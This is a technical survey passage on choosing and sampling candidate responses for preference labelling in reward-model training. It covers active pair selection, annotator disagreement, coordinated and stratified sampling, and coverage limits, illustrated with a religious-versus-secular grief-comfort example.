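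Their main experiment used human labels from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They represented the text with embeddings from a small Gemma model, chose pairs in batches of 50, and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their algorithm predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five alternatives. D-optimal design did well early on but then improved slowly. Uncertainty sampling, which always picks the pair with the smallest estimated difference, improved slowly at first but eventually came close to their algorithm's accuracy.

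In a second test, the trained reward models chose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models graded the choices. Zhao and Jun's algorithm did better than all five alternatives at each of three labelling budgets. Its lead over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

A synthetic experiment shows why picking only near-ties is risky. It used 100 pairs described by 15 features, with 60 easy pairs (true differences of 0.61 to 1) and 40 hard ones (about 0.045 to 0.09). The hard pairs all varied along nearly the same direction. Uncertainty sampling, which favors near-ties, concentrated on these pairs and learned little about the other directions, so its estimates for many of the easy pairs stayed imprecise. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than every other method. An algorithm by Zhao and Jun that plans each round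 of labels as an experimental design did best after both 10,048 and 20,000 labels.

Whether to prefer Zhao and Jun's approach depends on how much errors matter. If a reward model picks the wrong side of a near-tie, the user gets a reply they like slightly less, so spending many labels to settle it may be a poor use of money. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should order all the responses correctly, not just pick a winner. They leave open how much their gains improve the language model that developers then train. The size of a preference also matters in that training, because the ideal result depends on how much the rewards differ as well as which is higher.

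### Sets that are worth choosing from

In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (2010), a paper on product recommendation, Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier judged a whole set of options by how much a person's choice from it would improve the next recommendation. They proved that if people choose without error, the best set to ask about is also the best set to offer, meaning the one from which the person can expect to get the most value.

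Suppose a reader is equally likely to want only religious comfort or only secular comfort, and a reply scores 1 if it is the right kind and 0 if it is the wrong kind. If both replies are secular, the reader gets an average score of 0.5, and their choice doesn't show which kind to offer next. The best pair has one reply of each kind, because the reader can then always choose a reply that scores 1, and their choice shows which kind they want.

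This makes the best set to offer easier to find. Adding responses one at a time, always choosing the most valuable next one, gives a nearly optimal set because each response adds less value the more responses the set already has. Viappiani and Boutilier give limits on how much this shortcut can lose when people sometimes choose by mistake.

Their criterion also leaves out contrasts that wouldn't affect anyone's decision. A sermon that no reader would pick adds nothing to a set's value, even if it differs greatly from the others. D-optimal design might include it for its unusual features, particularly if the design doesn't account for predicted preferences.

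### When people disagree

The methods so far mostly treat labels as noisy evidence about a single set of weights. Suppose half of readers assign religious replies a reward 2 higher than secular ones, and the other half assign them a reward 2 lower. Each reader picks their preferred kind 88% of the time, but the pooled labels split 50–50. A developer who fits one reward model to them will conclude that people are indifferent, and collecting more labels will make the developer more confident in that conclusion.

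Selection rules can waste much of the budget on such a pair. Its predicted preference stays near 50%, so uncertainty sampling keeps choosing it. Zhao and Jun's rule can also waste labels on it, because the number needed to settle a pair grows without limit as the pooled difference approaches zero. Their guarantees assume that no pair is exactly tied.

A developer can distinguish a real tie from a hidden split by collecting more than one label from each person and recording who gave each label. If everyone is indifferent, a reader's choices on two such pairs will favor the same kind of response half the time. With the two opposed groups, they will do so about 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²). Collecting one label from each of twice as many people can't distinguish the two cases unless the developer knows something else about those people, such as their religion.

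The reliability scores of Liu and colleagues don't solve this problem. Their β can't be negative, so it can represent a careless annotator but not one who consistently wants the opposite. Among mostly secular annotators, a devout reader who always picks the religious reply would look unreliable, and the method would select that reader less often.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies whom to ask directly. It starts with a collection of personas, each a written user profile, and a language model that predicts which of two responses each persona would prefer. The developer can collect true labels for only 20% of the comparisons and uses the model's predictions for the rest.

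The method estimates how wrong a model's prediction is likely to be by checking it against three other models. If the first model gives a 50% chance that a persona prefers the religious reply and the others give the same figure, the expected squared error is 0.25. If the first model gives 90% and the others give 20%, it is 0.65. Uncertainty sampling would select the first case, but a true label is likely to correct more in the second. The method can also give extra priority to personas whose preferences the data represent badly, or to a group that the developer designates.

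When both priorities were used, models trained on the resulting labels closed 75–86% of the average accuracy gap between training only on predicted labels and training only on true labels. Uncertainty-based selection closed 40–49%. The difference was clearest in the training labels for the worst-represented tenth of personas. These labels scored about 87 out of 100 for accuracy with the method of Ding and colleagues, but only about 82 with uncertainty-based selection, almost the same as with random selection.

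These results are limited mainly because the personas' preferences were synthetic and the gains in the trained models were small in absolute terms, with an average lead of 0.3 to 0.5 points over the next-best method. Doubling the weight on a designated tenth of the personas raised the accuracy of their labels by 9 to 10 points, but it used over a third of the budget and left the other personas' preferences less well represented.

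Using a language model to supply labels creates another problem for active selection. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a judge's errors may cancel across ordinary comparisons but not across those a selection rule picks. For example, a judge might overrate religious replies to questions about grief and underrate them equally in career advice. In a balanced sample, the two errors cancel in the estimated weight on religious content. If the rule mostly picks questions about grief because the replies there differ more, the overrating dominates.

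Even when human labels are accurate, how much the candidates differ can determine which group's preference appears to win. Suppose 65% of readers mildly prefer religious content (weight 1) and 35% strongly dislike it (weight −4). The table shows how often each group picks the more religious of two replies.

| Distance between replies | Mild majority | Strong minority | All readers |
|---|---|---|---|
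| 1 | 73% | 2% | 48% |
| 2 | 88% | Under 0.1% | 57% |

At a distance of 1, the less religious reply narrowly wins, because the minority is nearly unanimous and the majority often picks the reply it leans against. At a distance of 2, both groups choose fairly consistently, so the majority's preference wins. In general, people who feel strongly have more influence when the replies differ only slightly, and as the difference grows, the result comes closer to a count of how many people lean each way.

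No single reward per response can reproduce both rows, because a Bradley–Terry model that favours the more religious reply at each step must also favour it over two steps, and the same holds for the less religious reply. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that when a Bradley–Terry model can't fit the true preferences exactly, the best-fitting rewards depend on the distribution from which the responses were sampled. A developer who switches from independent sampling to sets with wider contrasts could therefore reverse a population's apparent preference even though no one's preferences have changed.

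## Antithetic, evenly spaced and without-replacement sampling

A developer can make the replies in a set differ more by coordinating the random numbers used to generate them. Unlike sampling without replacement, antithetic and evenly spaced sampling do this without changing any reply's marginal distribution, so the set still gives an unbiased estimate of how well the model serves people.

### Draws that offset each other

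Statisticians developed these methods to estimate averages more precisely. Suppose X and Y are two draws with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

Var((X + Y)/2) = (Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 Cov(X, Y)) / 4 = σ²(1 + ρ)/2

If the draws are independent, ρ is zero and the average has half the variance of a single draw. If they are negatively correlated, one tends to be too low when the other is too high, so their errors partly cancel and the variance falls further.

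The classic way to get a negative correlation is to draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and use 1 − U as the second draw. Each number is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval, but when one is high the other is low. Suppose we want to estimate the average of U², which is 1/3. If U is 0.9, the pair gives 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. The variance of the pair's average is 1/180, compared with 8/180 for two independent draws, so one antithetic pair is as precise as 16 independent draws.

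The same trick works for other distributions. You find the share of the distribution that lies below the first draw, subtract it from 1, and take the value that has the resulting share below it (Wu, Goodman and Ermon, 2019, *Differentiable Antithetic Sampling for Variance Reduction in Stochastic Variational Inference*). The two values have the same marginal distribution but aren't independent.

Antithetic sampling can work well in image generators. A diffusion model turns a list of random numbers, z, into a picture by removing noise in steps. The numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero, so −z is as likely as z. In *Antithetic Noise in Diffusion Models*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated pictures from both z and −z and subtracted the average picture. The correlation between the paired pictures' pixels was −0.54 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and −0.86 for a model trained on small photographs,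 compared with about zero for pictures from independent noise. Antithetic pairs narrowed the confidence intervals for some image statistics by up to 90%.

Antithetic sampling is harder to apply to text because a language model picks each token from a list whose order is largely arbitrary. In the running example, suppose a single number U between 0 and 1 determines the whole reply, and religious comfort occupies the top 5% of U's range. U gives a religious reply when it is above 0.95, and 1 − U gives one when U is below 0.05. The pair never contains two religious replies, so its coverage is 10%, slightly above the 9.75% for independent pairs. But if religious comfort occupied the middle 5%, from 0.475 to 0.525, either both replies would be religious or neither would. Coverage would drop to 5%, and the variance of the average would be twice as high as with independent draws.

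### Arithmetic sampling

Evenly spaced draws avoid that problem because no two of them can land in the same narrow interval. *Arithmetic Sampling* (Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to use them with language models, borrowed from arithmetic coding, a data compression method that represents a whole message as one number between 0 and 1.

Each possible text is assigned an interval between 0 and 1 whose width equals its probability. Suppose a model starts its reply with "I'm" 70% of the time, "Grief" 20% and "May" 10%. Texts that start with "I'm" then fall between 0 and 0.70, those that start with "Grief" between 0.70 and 0.90, and those that start with "May" between 0.90 and 1. If "I'm" is followed by "so" 80% of the time and "truly" 20%, texts that start with "I'm so" fall between 0 and 0.56, and those that start with "I'm truly" between 0.56 and 0.70. Each further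 token divides the interval again, until every complete text has its own.

To produce four replies, the software draws one random shift, say 0.17, and places four codes a quarter apart: 0.17, 0.42, 0.67 and 0.92. A code that passes 1 wraps around to the start. The replies from the first two codes begin with "I'm so", the third with "I'm truly" and the fourth with "May".

The software decodes each code one token at a time, without listing all the possible texts. To decode 0.67, it finds that the code falls in the interval for "I'm" and lies 0.67/0.70, or about 0.96, of the way along it. It uses 0.96 as the code for the next token and gets "truly", since 0.96 is above 0.80. It repeats the rescaling until the reply is complete. Decoding one code doesn't depend on the others, so different machines can write the four replies at the same time, and the extra computation is negligible.

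The shared shift keeps the method unbiased. The shift is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, so each code taken alone is too, and each reply has the model's usual distribution. Without a shift, some texts would be over-represented. For example, if a model answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, a single code fixed at 0.5 always gives A.

With k codes spaced 1/k apart, an interval narrower than 1/k can't contain two of them. In a set of four replies, no text or opening with a probability below 25% can appear twice, and any with a probability of at least 25% must appear. Vilnis and colleagues space their N codes 1/(N + 1) apart, which leaves one gap twice as wide as the others. Their guarantee against duplicates still holds, with a threshold of 20% for four replies. They also state that a text with a probability above 1/(N + 1) must appear, but that is wrong for their spacing. If it were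 true, a single draw (N = 1) would always produce a text whose probability is 60%. Later papers use a spacing of 1/k, which fixes this.

Averages over the set remain valid, but formulas that assume independent replies don't. For instance, a developer can't use the usual formula to calculate a standard error from the spread of replies within one set.

### What the tests found

No study appears to have used these samplers to collect human preferences. The existing tests mostly use tasks with reference answers, such as translation and mathematics.

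Vilnis and colleagues had a small model translate sentences from English into French, with 5, 10 or 20 translations per sentence. They scored each translation with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The average score was about the same as with independent sampling, as it should be when the marginal distribution is unchanged. The best translation in each set improved:

| Translations per sentence | Independent sampling | Arithmetic sampling | Beam search |
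|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.74 | 43.20 | 44.15 |
| 10 | 45.90 | 46.62 | 47.00 |
| 20 | 48.68 | 49.39 | 49.94 |

Beam search keeps the most probable partial texts at each step, so it avoids duplicates but has to compare all the candidates after every token. Arithmetic sampling closed between 33% and 63% of the gap without those comparisons. It also halved the standard deviation of the estimated average score once there were about 16 translations per sentence.

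Amballa, Parashar and colleagues (2024), in *Quasi-Random Multi-Sample Inference for Large Language Models*, had models attempt each problem 40 times and took the most common answer. On school mathematics problems, arithmetic sampling raised accuracy by 4.75 percentage points for one model and 3.25 for another. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the gains were only 0.1 and 1.05 points. The researchers suggest that varied reasoning can help more on open-ended problems.

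*QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest reduction in attempts. Li and colleagues tested small models on four kinds of puzzle, including sudoku and mazes. With evenly spaced codes, the models needed 25–47% fewer attempts than with independent sampling to reach the same chance of at least one correct solution. Placing one random point in each of k equal segments helped less.

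They then used the samplers in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts each puzzle eight times and learns by comparing the attempts. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, it learns nothing from them. Coordinated draws made such groups less common, and the model reached the same accuracy in half as many training steps. Preference comparisons have a similar problem when all the candidate responses are secular.

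Puzzles suit these methods unusually well, though. The answers were short, and Li and colleagues chose tasks with a small set of symbols so that the same answer couldn't be written in many ways. They say longer reasoning would need a definition of coverage based on meaning.

### A limit on coverage

However a developer coordinates the draws, there is a limit to what they can achieve while each candidate keeps the model's marginal distribution. Let p be the chance that a single candidate expresses some stance, and let M be the number of candidates in a set of k that do. The expected value of M is kp, because expected values add up whether or not the draws are independent. Every covered set has an M of at least 1, so

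coverage = P(M ≥ 1) ≤ E[M] = kp

Coverage also can't exceed 100%, so the limit is min(1, kp). Li and colleagues prove the same bound for the chance of solving a puzzle in k attempts.

In the running example, 1,000 sets of four contain 4,000 replies, of which about 200 are religious. With perfect coordination, no set contains more than one religious reply, so about 200 sets (20%) include one. With independent sampling, some sets get two or more, so only about 185 sets include any. Perfect coordination therefore gains only about 15 sets in 1,000.

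The gain is larger for more common stances:

| Share of replies with the stance | Coverage with four independent replies | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 4% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 20% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 40% |
| 25% | 68.4% | 100% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 100% |

The ratio of the limit to independent coverage is highest when p is 1/k. For sets of four, the limit is then 1.46 times independent coverage. The ratio is lower for rarer stances, which have little overlap to remove, and for more common ones, which already have high coverage.

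Given this ratio, coordinated draws in Zhang and colleagues' tests could have raised coverage of traditional values from 15% to at most 22%, and of survival values from 30% to at most 44%, regardless of how the stances were distributed across prompts and models. Asking the models for diverse values did better on both.

Coordination also saves few labels when one kind of reply is rare. In the running example, it can raise the share of mixed pairs, with one religious and one secular reply, only from 9.5% to 10%, which cuts the number of labels needed by about 5%. If the model were evenly split between the two kinds of comfort, coordination could raise that share from 50% to 100% and halve the number of labels. These samplers are therefore best at making sets reflect divisions that the model already expresses often.

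A developer can exceed the limit only by making the stance more common than it is in the model's own output, as stratified sampling does on purpose. Coordinated draws can still help fill a candidate pool. With 20 replies, the limit for a 5% stance reaches 100%, while independent sampling would include it 64% of the time. If religious comfort occupied a single interval, one of 20 evenly spaced codes would always fall in it.

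### When a stance is scattered

In practice, a stance rarely occupies one interval, because arithmetic sampling orders texts like a dictionary, by their first token, then their second, and so on. "I'm so sorry. I'll pray for you" is close to "I'm so sorry. Take all the time you need", but may be far from "May God comfort you". Religious comfort is therefore likely to be scattered over many small intervals, and two codes can land in different intervals but both produce religious comfort.

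How much this matters depends on where the intervals fall. With four evenly spaced codes, the coverage of religious comfort would be

- 20% if it occupied one interval
- about 18.5% if it were scattered finely and without a pattern
- 5% if it occupied four equal intervals exactly a quarter apart, because all four codes would then land on religious replies together.

The last case is contrived, but it shows that the guarantee against duplicates applies to texts and openings and doesn't extend to stances.

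Long replies are likely to be close to the middle case. Four evenly spaced codes force differences only in the first few choices the model makes. Once an opening's probability drops below 25%, at most one code can fall in its interval, and the rest of that reply depends on the code's position within the interval, which is almost unrelated to the other replies. If the first choices are between "I'm so sorry" and "I'm truly sorry", the even spacing varies only the wording, and the replies are practically independent by the time the model chooses between prayer and patience.

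Changing the order of the vocabulary can help when a single token carries the meaning. Amballa and colleagues used a random order and suggested that ordering tokens by meaning might work better. Sato (2026), in *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off*, tried this by arranging each model's tokens in a loop with similar tokens next to each other. Building the loop takes a few minutes at most, and developers can reuse it for every prompt. The new order doesn't change the probability of any reply.

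One of Sato's test questions asks for a day of the year when most people call home. With the usual token order, three evenly spaced codes gave "Christmas", "christmas" and "Halloween" as the first tokens. Reordering the tokens put the two spellings of Christmas side by side, so the codes couldn't select both and instead gave "christmas", "Thanksgiving" and "Mother".

Sato measured the benefit on a set of such questions by counting how many of the most common human answers appeared among three replies. Evenly spaced codes raised this coverage by about 2 to 4 percentage points over independent sampling, but reordering the vocabulary contributed at most 0.33 points of that. The answers were only a word or a phrase long. A reply about grief can express a religious outlook in many ways that share no token, so reordering would probably help even less with such replies.

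### Sampling without replacement

Another way to avoid repetition is to sample without replacement, which means drawing one text, removing it from the options, rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and drawing again.

Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them*, showed how to sample without replacement from a language model in a single pass. Their method builds on a known trick for drawing one item, which adds a separate random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each item's probability. Each random number is computed as −log(−log U), where U is uniform between 0 and 1. The item with the highest total is a correct random draw, and the items with the k highest totals are k draws without replacement. This is called Gumbel-top-k sampling.

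A language model can produce too many texts to give each one a random number. Kool and colleagues avoid this by working with openings. The highest total among all the texts that share an opening also follows a Gumbel distribution, shifted by the logarithm of the opening's probability. The software can therefore draw that highest total first and work out the totals for longer openings as it needs them. After each token, it keeps only the k openings with the highest totals. This gives exactly the same result as scoring every text, but the software has to compare the candidates after every token, as beam search does.

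Sampling without replacement changes the marginal distribution. The customer-service model from earlier denies a request 1.9% of the time at a temperature of 1. Two independent draws include a denial about 3.8% of the time, and no sampler that keeps the marginals can exceed 2 × 1.9%. Two draws without replacement include one about 6% of the time, because the first draw usually removes the most likely option. This exceeds the coverage limit but makes a simple average over the set biased. To correct this, Kool and colleagues weight each text according to how much more likely it was to be included.

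In their translation tests, this weighting gave more precise estimates of the average score than independent sampling at temperatures below 0.5, and similarly precise ones at 0.5. When the probability is concentrated on a few translations, independent sampling wastes draws on repeats.

The method helps much less when replies are long. If a model gives each token it writes a probability of 50%, a particular 100-token reply has a probability of about 8 in 10^31. Independent sampling would almost never produce it twice, and removing it from the options leaves the other probabilities practically unchanged. In the running example, the chance that the next reply is secular would still be 95%. The method guarantees four different strings, but all four could make the same point, that healing takes time, in slightly different words. Sato likewise criticizes sampling without replacement for not directly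 preventing replies with the same meaning.

### When the draws should be alike

Negative correlation is useful for averages, but it makes differences harder to estimate. The variance of a difference is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

The covariance has a minus sign in the variance of a difference, so positively correlated draws reduce that variance. Statisticians get such draws by using the same random numbers for both quantities, a method called common random numbers. A developer comparing how well two models serve people is estimating a difference, so both models' replies should be sampled with the same random numbers.

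Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, tested sharing random numbers between models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. If two models are identical, independent sampling will sometimes make one look better by luck. With the same random numbers, they give identical replies and always tie. When models are similar but not identical, good and bad luck tend to affect both. On benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, sharing random numbers cut the number of samples needed to reach the same conclusions by up to 75%.

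Sharing them can also change the result when people or models judge pairs of replies. Suppose model A offers religious comfort 5% of the time and model B 10%, and a reader always prefers a religious reply to a secular one and has no preference otherwise.

| | B wins | A wins | B's share of decided comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 9.5% | 4.5% | 68% |
| Shared draws, religious comfort at the top of the interval | 5% | 0% | 100% |

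B leads by five percentage points with either way of pairing the replies, but its share of the decided comparisons depends on which one the developer uses. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that with more than two models, the pairing method can change the models' ranking, however many samples there are. They also found that win rates differed between the pairing methods when a strong language model judged replies to real users' prompts.

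Developers may want similar replies for other reasons too. *Waste Not, Want Not* (2025) uses shared random numbers to make a model's answers more consistent with each other without changing each answer's marginal distribution. Such consistency would be counterproductive in a candidate set meant to reveal what a reader values.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, use "antithetic sampling" to mean sharing random numbers to create a positive correlation, a method usually called common random numbers. LLaDA is a language model that writes by filling in masked tokens, so it has no simple way to compute the exact probability of a response, which DPO requires. Zhu and colleagues estimate this probability by masking random parts of the response and checking how well the model restores them. DPO compares the estimates for the model in training and the starting model, so they apply the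 same masks to both.

Sharing the masks reduced the variance of the score that DPO uses from 2,183.7 to 2.2. The effect on the trained model was much smaller and not always positive. With shared masks, the model scored 51.2 instead of 47.0 on a programming test, but 13.9 instead of 15.6 on a test of open-ended requests. Zhu and colleagues applied the method to response pairs that already had preference labels, so it did not affect which responses were compared.

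## Stratified sampling of responses

In stratified sampling, a developer divides the possible responses into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and decides in advance how many candidates to draw from each. In the running example, the strata are religious and secular comfort. Coordinated random numbers can raise the coverage of religious comfort to at most 20%, but reserving places for religious replies can raise it to 100%.

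### Variance within and between strata

Write W for a stratum's share of the model's replies, m for its average reward and v for the variance of rewards inside it. If M is the overall average, then

total variance = (sum of W × v) + (sum of W × (m − M)²)

The first sum is the variance within strata and the second is the variance between them. Suppose the religious reader gives religious replies an average reward of 1 and secular ones an average of 0, and the rewards within each kind have a variance of 0.04. The overall average is 0.05, and the variance between strata is 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475. Adding the variance of 0.04 within strata gives a total of 0.0875.

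Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the sample as it has in the model's output. This removes the variance between strata, because the number of religious replies no longer depends on chance. *Why stratification may hurt, & how much* (Klaassen and Lenstra, 2008) shows this for yes-or-no outcomes. Proportional allocation is therefore never less precise than independent sampling if the same item can come up twice, as it can with a language model.

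It does little for coverage, though. Five per cent of four places is a fifth of a place, so the developer would put one religious reply in every fifth set, and coverage would still be only 20%.

Stratifying also improves precision less when the average covers many prompts. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026) split the variance of an average over N prompts with K responses each into two parts in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*. One part comes from differences between prompts and falls only as N grows. The other comes from differences between responses to the same prompt, and stratifying the responses can reduce only this part.

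### Equal allocation and reweighting

Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number of places, so a set of four would hold two religious and two secular replies. Coverage is 100% if the model always follows the instruction. If it wrote a secular reply to one in five requests for a religious one, coverage would be 96% with two places reserved for religious replies and 80% with one.

Stratified sampling also makes the labels more informative: the religious reader's choice from two religious and two secular replies gives about 4.3 times as much information about the weight on religious content as a choice from four replies sampled independently.

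However, a simple average over these sets gives 0.5 instead of the model's true average of 0.05. To correct this, the developer multiplies each stratum's average by its share of the model's output and adds the results, which gives 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05. The developer can estimate the shares by generating a thousand replies and sorting them automatically.

Reweighting reduces precision. For n rated replies and H strata, *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) gives the variance of the estimated average as (sum of W × v)/n under proportional allocation and H × (sum of W² × v)/n under equal allocation. The table shows these variances multiplied by n.

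| Reader | Independent | Proportional | Equal, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers religious replies by 1 | 0.0875 | 0.0400 | 0.0724 |
| Has no preference | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0.0724 |

Equal allocation assigns half the ratings to replies that carry only 5% of the weight in the average. It still beats independent sampling for the reader with a preference, because it removes the variance between strata. The reader without a preference has no such variance to remove, so 1,000 ratings are only as precise as about 550 independent ones. Klaassen and Lenstra prove that when the strata have the same average, any allocation other than the proportional one is less precise than ignoring the strata.

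These weights work for ratings of single replies, but a preference label records a choice from a whole set. When four replies are sampled independently, only about 1.4% of sets contain two religious replies, and most contain none. The stratified design never produces an all-secular set, so reweighting its labels cannot directly show what people would choose from one. The developer has to fit a choice model, then average the estimated rewards, weighting each type of reply by how often the language model produces it.

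### Strata proposed by the model

*SimpleStrat* (Wong, Orlovskiy and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to get strata from the language model itself. When asked to name a US state, GPT-4 put 87% of its probability on California. But a model that keeps giving the same answer may still be able to describe how the possible answers divide into groups.

Their method has three steps:

1. The model proposes true-or-false properties that would split the possible answers in half, as in a game of twenty questions. One example is whether a state lies east of the Mississippi.
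2. The model estimates what share of valid answers has each property. It then keeps at most three properties, preferring those closest to 50%.
3. The software picks a combination of properties at random, according to the estimated shares, and adds it to the prompt. The model might then have to name a state east of the Mississippi and south of the Missouri Compromise line.

The software calculates each combination's share by multiplying the shares of its properties, which assumes that the properties are independent. If no valid answer fits a combination, the model can reply "Invalid" and the software draws again.

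Wong and colleagues tested SimpleStrat on CoverageQA, a set of 105 questions with an average of 28.7 equally good answers each. They curated ten questions by hand and generated the rest from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They asked GPT-4o each question 100 times and measured the share of valid answers that appeared at least once. SimpleStrat raised this share by about 20 percentage points on the curated questions, but by at most 5 points on the Wikidata ones. When asked for one of the Great Lakes at a temperature of 1.5, GPT-4o named Huron once in 100 attempts and never named Ontario, whereas all five lakes appeared with SimpleStrat.

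For four Llama 3 models, the researchers could calculate the probability of every answer. They measured how far these probabilities were from an even spread with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The average divergence fell from 2.80 to 1.66 on the curated questions and from 2.85 to 2.49 on the others.

SimpleStrat's shares describe the valid answers, so they can differ from the rates at which the model produces those answers. This makes sense for US states, but nobody has a list of all valid replies to someone in grief. If the model estimated that half of those replies are religious, a set of four would include a religious one 94% of the time. If it estimated 5%, the chance would be 18.5%, the same as with independent sampling. SimpleStrat also prefers properties that about half the answers share, which would make good opening questions in a game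 of twenty questions, so it is less likely to stratify on rare stances.

In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) asked a model for five broad directions and divided 150 responses equally among them, rather than by estimated share. Their 12 tasks involved writing stories, writing slogans and finding new uses for everyday objects. They also tried telling the model to make each response stand out from others it might give. The table shows how much each approach increased the average embedding distance between responses, compared with independent sampling.

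| Model | Told to stand out | Five directions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

With GPT-5.4, using both took 1.6 times as many tokens as independent sampling. Showing the model earlier responses and asking for something different gave about the same gain but took 3.7 times as many. Automatic quality scores showed no clear drop, but no people rated the responses. The directions for a slogan or a story may also have nothing to do with values.

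More elaborate strata aren't necessarily better. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, had a small model draw a tree of approaches to a programming problem and then follow several branches. They compared this with a plain list of approaches. In both cases, they gave the model each approach as a hidden instruction, discarded any response that mentioned it, and trained the model on the correct solutions.

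They tested the trained models on problems that the original model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. The original model's chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts averaged 0.9%. Training on independent samples raised it to 1.1%, training with the tree to 6.7%, and training with the list to 7.6%. Programming has no direct equivalent of a value, but the result suggests that developers should try a simple list of stances before building a hierarchy.

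### Strata found by clustering

A developer can generate many responses and group them with an algorithm instead of naming strata in advance. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected a response from each of 65 language models for every prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 2,080 judgments per prompt. They sorted the responses into five clusters and kept one from each, which left ten pairs.

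Jin and colleagues ran K-means clustering on the responses' embeddings. The algorithm starts with five centres, assigns each response to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its responses, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. They kept the response closest to each centre, except in the cluster containing GPT-4's response, where they kept GPT-4's to make sure every set had at least one good response.

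This is equal allocation, since a cluster of three gets as many places as a cluster of thirty. A rare stance benefits only if it forms its own cluster, however, and K-means favours large groups. The algorithm tries to minimise the total squared distance between responses and their centres. Separating groups of a and b responses whose centres are a distance d apart reduces that total by

(a × b / (a + b)) × d²

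Suppose that 30 of the 65 responses about grief use bullet points and 35 don't, while 3 are religious and 62 are secular. Splitting them by format reduces the total squared distance within clusters by 16.2 × d², where d is the distance between the two groups' means. Splitting them by religion reduces it by 2.9 × d². With two clusters, religion is the better split only if the religious replies are more than about 2.4 times as far from the secular ones as the bulleted replies are from the rest. Embeddings often place replies to the same prompt close together even when they disagree, so this condition is hard to meet. More clusters make it easier, but each one adds a response for people to read.

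Jin and colleagues used language models to label the responses, scoring them for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness. They weren't trying to learn about values. Models trained on their data generally outperformed models trained on other Chinese datasets, but the comparisons were between whole datasets, so they don't show how much the clustering contributed.

### Strata from people's survey answers

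In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) start from positions that real people hold, taken from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing. They then applied proportional allocation to people instead of responses, drawing 100 respondents from each of 20 countries to match the population's mix of sex, age and education.

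For each respondent and question group, a language model received the person's answers and demographic details and wrote realistic requests for advice. Each request had a preferred reply that matched the person's answers and a dispreferred reply that took a contrasting position. A second prompt expanded both replies to full length. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions, and the preferred reply advises against it and recommends official channels.

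The resulting dataset has about 500,000 pairs, each meant to contrast two positions, even if a model would rarely express either unprompted. Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries. They compared the models' answers to 900 dilemmas with the countries' scores in GLOBE, an independent study of cultural differences. Training reduced the average error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India).

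For India, training on about 5,000 pairs based on real survey answers reduced the error by 18.1%, while training on about as many pairs based on fictional personas reduced it by 7.0%.

People in India, Brazil and Japan also judged which of two replies was more typical of their country's values. They chose the trained model's reply over the original model's 66% of the time, though the result for Brazil alone could have been due to chance. The comparison used prompts on which the models' automatic scores differed most, so the figure might be lower for ordinary prompts.

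A model told that a respondent is an elderly Japanese man could ignore his answers and generate stereotyped opinions. To check for this, the researchers read 50 pairs with their prompts and found that 98% were faithful to the respondent's answers. With a sample that small, the true failure rate could be around 10%. They also compared the requests written for people with similar backgrounds and values, and only 3.3% of these pairs had an embedding similarity above 0.75. Occasional mistakes occurred, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

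A more basic limitation is that nobody chose between these replies. The labels assume that someone's answer to a survey question predicts which advice they would prefer, but a person who says work matters more than leisure might still want to be told to take a holiday. A developer could test the assumption by showing people both replies and recording their choices.

The trained models also lost most of the variety in the data. The differences between the five countries' models were 18% as large as the differences between the countries. Supervised training on the preferred replies raised this figure to 30%.

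### Covering several dimensions at once

Strata cover only the dimensions that somebody thought of. If a developer reserves places for religious and secular comfort, the replies may still all encourage the reader to seek company, with none suggesting time alone. Adding that dimension doubles the number of strata from two to four. Each further two-way division doubles it again, so ten divisions in total would make 1,024 strata.

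*CoEval* (2026), a system for generating test questions, combines attributes such as topic and difficulty into strata. It guarantees each stratum a minimum number of questions, equal to the total number of questions divided by the number of strata, rounded down. If the same rule were applied to replies, the minimum would be zero whenever there were fewer replies than strata, as with four replies and eight strata.

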